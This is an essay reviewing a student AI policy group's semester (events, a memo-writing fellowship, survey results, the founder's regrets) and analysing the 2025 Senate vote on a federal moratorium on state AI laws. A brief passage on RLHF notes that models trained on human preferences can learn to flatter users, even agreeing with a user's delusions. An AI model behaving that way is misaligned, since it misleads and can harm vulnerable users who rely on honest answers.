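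Members also spent three hours at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but doesn't regulate. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's office for testing advanced models. For 45 minutes the students talked with one of the main writers of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy. The founder arranged the visit through a friend of a friend, and he advises other organisers near Washington to email the agency and ask for one.

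The largest event was a conference from 9 to 12 April for 35 students from universities across the East Coast, including five from George Washington. They heard from people at research organisations including RAND and the Center for a New American Security, and attended workshops and informal meals meant to help them get AI policy jobs in Washington. Eight students planned it, most of whom had apparently met at Kairos's retreat in January. The founder had argued against a spring date because the organisers had less than three months to arrange dozens of guests and a budget of thousands of dollars. He now says he was wrong, and gives most of the credit to two organisers from Georgetown and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

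### The memo fellowship

AIPA's policy fellowship was a writing programme. Fellows committed to eight weekly 90-minute workshops. Each was expected to produce a policy memo good enough for a think tank and present it at a closing ceremony. The founder lectured for the first couple of weeks to bring everyone up to date. After that, fellows did research between workshops and brought drafts for the others to criticise. Kairos paid for AI subscriptions for the fellows.

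Twelve people signed up and five finished. A sixth planned to complete her memo over the summer. Fellows often missed workshops or arrived without having done the work, which left the others with little to discuss. Most fellows put off writing. The founder thinks some of them could have written better memos, and he wonders whether the fellowship was worth anyone's time.

He had privately written down his goals at the start of the semester, so he couldn't adjust them later to fit the results.

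| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active members | 20 | About 12 regulars; about 50 people came at least once |
| Major events | 4 | 5, counting the NIST visit and the conference |
| Members with technology policy or think-tank roles | 4 | 3, and 3 more waiting to hear |
| Members with published research papers | 5 | 5 |

The last row is generous, because the five papers appear to be the five memos, which AIPA published on its own newsletter.

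In the exit survey, members gave AIPA an average of 8.3 out of 10 for helping them learn about AI policy, 7.1 for helping their careers and 8.7 overall. The averages for everyone who came would almost certainly be lower, because students who came once and found the talk dull had no reason to fill in the survey in May, and neither did most of the people who dropped out of the fellowship. If the dozen regulars rated their experience at 8.7 and the other 38 people gave it a 5, the average across all 50 would be about 5.9. The founder also says he never heard from people who tried AIPA and disliked it.

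The question about learning is also flawed because people are poor judges of how much they have learned. Members rated their learning at 8.3, but the founder thinks most of them couldn't explain basic technical terms by the end. Both could be true if members learned a lot about institutions and little about the technology. A ten-question quiz in February and again in April would have been more informative than the rating.

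Running all this took the founder about 15 hours a week, more than any of his classes, and over 25 in the busiest weeks. About five other organisers each worked roughly five hours a week, for about 40 hours a week in total, or 560 over a 14-week semester. He is fairly confident that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy because of the group. That comes to nearly 190 hours of student time for each, plus a share of costs in the low thousands of dollars. This would be well worth it if he is right about all three, but the number is his own impression of people he knows and likes, and he admits that talented members might have got their jobs without him.

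### What the founder regrets

Most of the memos were about what he calls "mundane" AI policy, such as deepfakes, mental-health chatbots and using AI to speed up economic growth. His two favorites were an argument for lifting San Francisco's ban on software that helps landlords set rents, and a proposal to use language models to remedy forecasting failures in American intelligence.

He thinks many members finished the semester without understanding why people like him are so worried about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost everything. Roughly, the argument is that companies are trying to build it and may succeed within a few years, but nobody yet knows how to make it reliably do what people want. If he ran the group again, he would spend much more time on this argument. Members could still reject it, but he thinks they need to understand it to be well informed about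 AI policy.

That seems right, if only because California and New York now have laws on catastrophic risk. But the memo topics are also evidence of what politics students care about when they can choose freely. One good meeting on superintelligence beforehand would have left the choice to them and made it better informed.

His second regret is technical. He had kept AIPA accessible to students without a computing background, and by the end he thought most members couldn't accurately explain what a token is (a word or part of one), or any of the following:

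- A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each token, it works out how much the other tokens matter. In "The judge fined the company because it had lied", this is how the model can connect "it" with the company.
- A GPU is a chip that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. American export controls are largely about the best of these chips.
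- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second.
- Test-time compute is the computing power that a model uses while answering a question, as opposed to the power that its developer used to train it.

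A policy student could get by without understanding the transformer, but RLHF is useful to understand even for everyday topics. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to flatter. A student who knew this might write a memo on mental-health chatbots that proposes requiring developers to test whether the chatbot agrees with a user's delusions, instead of settling for a warning label.

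The founder describes himself as more of a policy person and would not feel knowledgeable enough to teach this material. He suggests holding events with the computer science department, where one professor already runs an AI safety lab for graduate students. Joint events are more realistic than expecting a new organiser to learn all the material, and they address the weakness of the short primers in the Berkeley and Columbia programmes.

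The founder's third regret is the format. The founder now thinks a reading group would have been more productive than the writing fellowship, and that members who want to write a memo can get help individually. Reading groups do seem to retain more of their members. Of AIPA's writing fellows, 42% finished, compared with about 85% in Georgia Tech's more selective policy cohorts. But a reading group would also have had trouble with unprepared members, unless they did the reading during the meeting.

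Writing can also work if the task is smaller and someone is waiting for the result. According to Yixiong and Parv, Georgia Tech members answered the two federal consultations in roughly three weeks of "panicked meetings" and writing. They shared the work and had a government deadline, whereas each AIPA fellow had a semester, their own topic and no particular reader. Columbia's outlines of a few paragraphs also make students commit to a claim without writing a complete paper.

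### A decade against three years

AIPA aims to get students into AI policy careers, in the hope that they will later make better decisions than whoever would otherwise have had the job. The founder was least sure that they would get to make those better decisions. A government career can take ten years or more to build, and he suspects that superintelligence is only two or three years away. A second-year student who joined in spring 2026 will graduate in 2028, about when he expects superintelligence to arrive.

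In reply to his own objection, he said that progress may be slower than he thinks and that a few people in the right posts at the right moment can sometimes make a large difference.

The first reply is sound but limited. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that powerful AI is more than ten years off, and that a student will have real influence only after ten years. Training the student then helps in one case out of four, while training an official who already has influence helps in all four. At the same cost, the student is the better choice only if they become more than four times as useful as the official. This may sometimes happen, since a student has a whole career ahead, but most members of a campus club won't become senior officials.

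The calculation understates students' prospects in one respect, because junior people in Washington have some influence. Many congressional offices give technology policy to an aide in their twenties, who briefs the member and may draft amendments. Think tanks can hire new graduates as research assistants. GovAI (2026), which has opened a permanent office in Washington, calls the next few years critical for American AI policy and hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. A student who graduates in 2027 could have such a job well before the founder's deadline.

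It also assumes that influence is worthless once very powerful AI exists. That would be true if the AI killed everyone or if a small group had already seized control. Otherwise, governments would still have to decide who may use the systems, who gets the profits and what to do about people who lose their jobs, and they would need more officials who understand AI.

Still, someone who shares the founder's timeline should probably start with people who already have policy jobs. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argued after the November 2026 elections that the next two years may be the most important there will ever be for AI. He thinks a strong standalone bill would be hard to pass, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House, but that Congress could still agree on popular measures such as protecting whistleblowers.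 Most of the aides who will work on those measures are already in Washington.

Several organisations now teach such people directly. In autumn 2026 GovAI offered a 12-week programme for staff in government and think tanks, with three hours of reading and a two-hour session a week. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* is an eight-week, part-time course for conservative policy professionals in Washington. The foundation also employs the mentor whom Kairos found for AIPA's founder. The Horizon Institute for Public Service promised meetings with hiring managers at its *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) for people changing careers, and many earlier participants went on to longer fellowships.

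These courses are much like a student policy fellowship, but participants can use the material at work the next day. AIPA's advantage is that it is cheap and reaches people before they have chosen a field. Its most valuable work on a short timeline was probably the careers talks and the April conference, which could lead to a job within months.

### The vote on state AI laws

The founder cites the federal moratorium on state AI laws as an example of a few people making a difference. He says it narrowly failed in the Senate in summer 2025 after a network of around a dozen AI safety activists opposed it, and that it could plausibly have passed without them. But Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the vote to remove it was 99 to 1, so the failure doesn't appear to have been narrow.

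The moratorium was a provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied compliance to federal internet grants, so a state could in principle have kept its laws by giving up the money. White House advisers supported the provision, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

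Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove the provision, they needed four Republicans for a majority of 51. Three Republicans had reportedly signed a letter against it and two more had expressed concerns, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. One of the three, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, then made a deal with the provision's sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas. The compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

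Blackburn abandoned the deal shortly before the vote and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the vote, quotes a reporter who at that point counted three likely Republican opponents. A conservative activist replied that there were more. With only three, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and the provision would have survived unless the vice-president voted to remove it.

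Nobody counted them, because Republican leaders gave up. Neil Chilson, who follows AI policy and is quoted in the same commentary, said the leadership wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the final vote on the bill. Even Cruz voted for removal, and the only senator who voted against it, Thom Tillis, had hardly been involved in the dispute. Chilson called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

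Some later evidence supports this reading. In April 2026, four Republican senators discussed AI at an event in a Washington restaurant, and The Washington Times (2026) described an emerging consensus that the federal government should head off the states with a national policy. All four were in the Senate in July 2025, so they were among the 99. They don't sound like firm defenders of state AI laws, though a national policy isn't the same as a moratorium, and they may have changed their minds since then.

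So "narrowly" is defensible, despite the final vote. The dozen activists are much harder to identify in accounts of the ban's defeat. Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, and Obsolete mentions more than 140 civil society groups. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) credits a conservative campaign whose members distrusted large technology companies. One of them, Mike Davis, asked viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and says he texted President Trump advising him to stay neutral.

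AI safety advocates took part in the wider fight. Encode, an advocacy group that a high-school student founded in 2020, has campaigned against federal attempts to override state AI laws, as the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Policy Frontier* (2026) mentions. When one or two votes decide an outcome, several groups can each be right that it would have gone the other way without them. The founder's activists may have been necessary in this sense, though he concedes that nobody can know, and they clearly weren't sufficient on their own.

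The opponents' arguments are also awkward for him. Blackburn spoke about children, artists and conservatives whom technology companies might exploit. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* reports that hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk aloud, but presumes that it mattered in the background. The issues that won were close to the "mundane" ones in his fellows' memos. In June 2025, a student who could explain a state deepfake law to a Republican office would have been more useful than one who could explain superintelligence.

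The commentary argues that this lesson applies only to blocking a bad bill, when opponents can use any objection that works. To pass a good bill, supporters have to say what it is really for. A reader drew the opposite lesson, that a bill's supporters should add whatever other people care about until they have a majority. Both have a point, but a law that nobody has defended for its main purpose is easy to weaken in the final negotiation, when coalition members trade away the parts they don't care about.

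The example also makes the timing problem worse. Governors and attorneys general have had long careers, and few recent graduates can text the president. Even Encode's Nathan Calvin had degrees in law and public policy and had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. The victory also wasn't final. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* reported that supporters of the moratorium were already planning another attempt when Trump signed the bill.

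### After the founder left

Three of AIPA's main organisers, including the founder, left the university at the end of the spring. The founder had already chosen a successor from the organising team and planned to work with her over the summer. He had spent a month of the spring, about a third of the time available, recruiting people and announcing the group, and he wanted her to be ready when classes began in August.

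AIPA doesn't appear to have published anything about its autumn activities, so it's unclear whether it replaced the writing fellowship with a reading group, or met at all. Handovers often go badly, and the founders of UBC AI Safety found it hard to identify successors even though they knew from the start that they would graduate. AIPA had a named leader before the summer and a host society with its own officers and members, which improves its chances, but it lost the person who had done more than a third of the work.

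The founder said that if AIPA shut down soon after he graduated, starting it would probably not have been worth the effort. That standard seems too strict. If three people really did change careers because of one semester, they will have done so even if the group shuts down.
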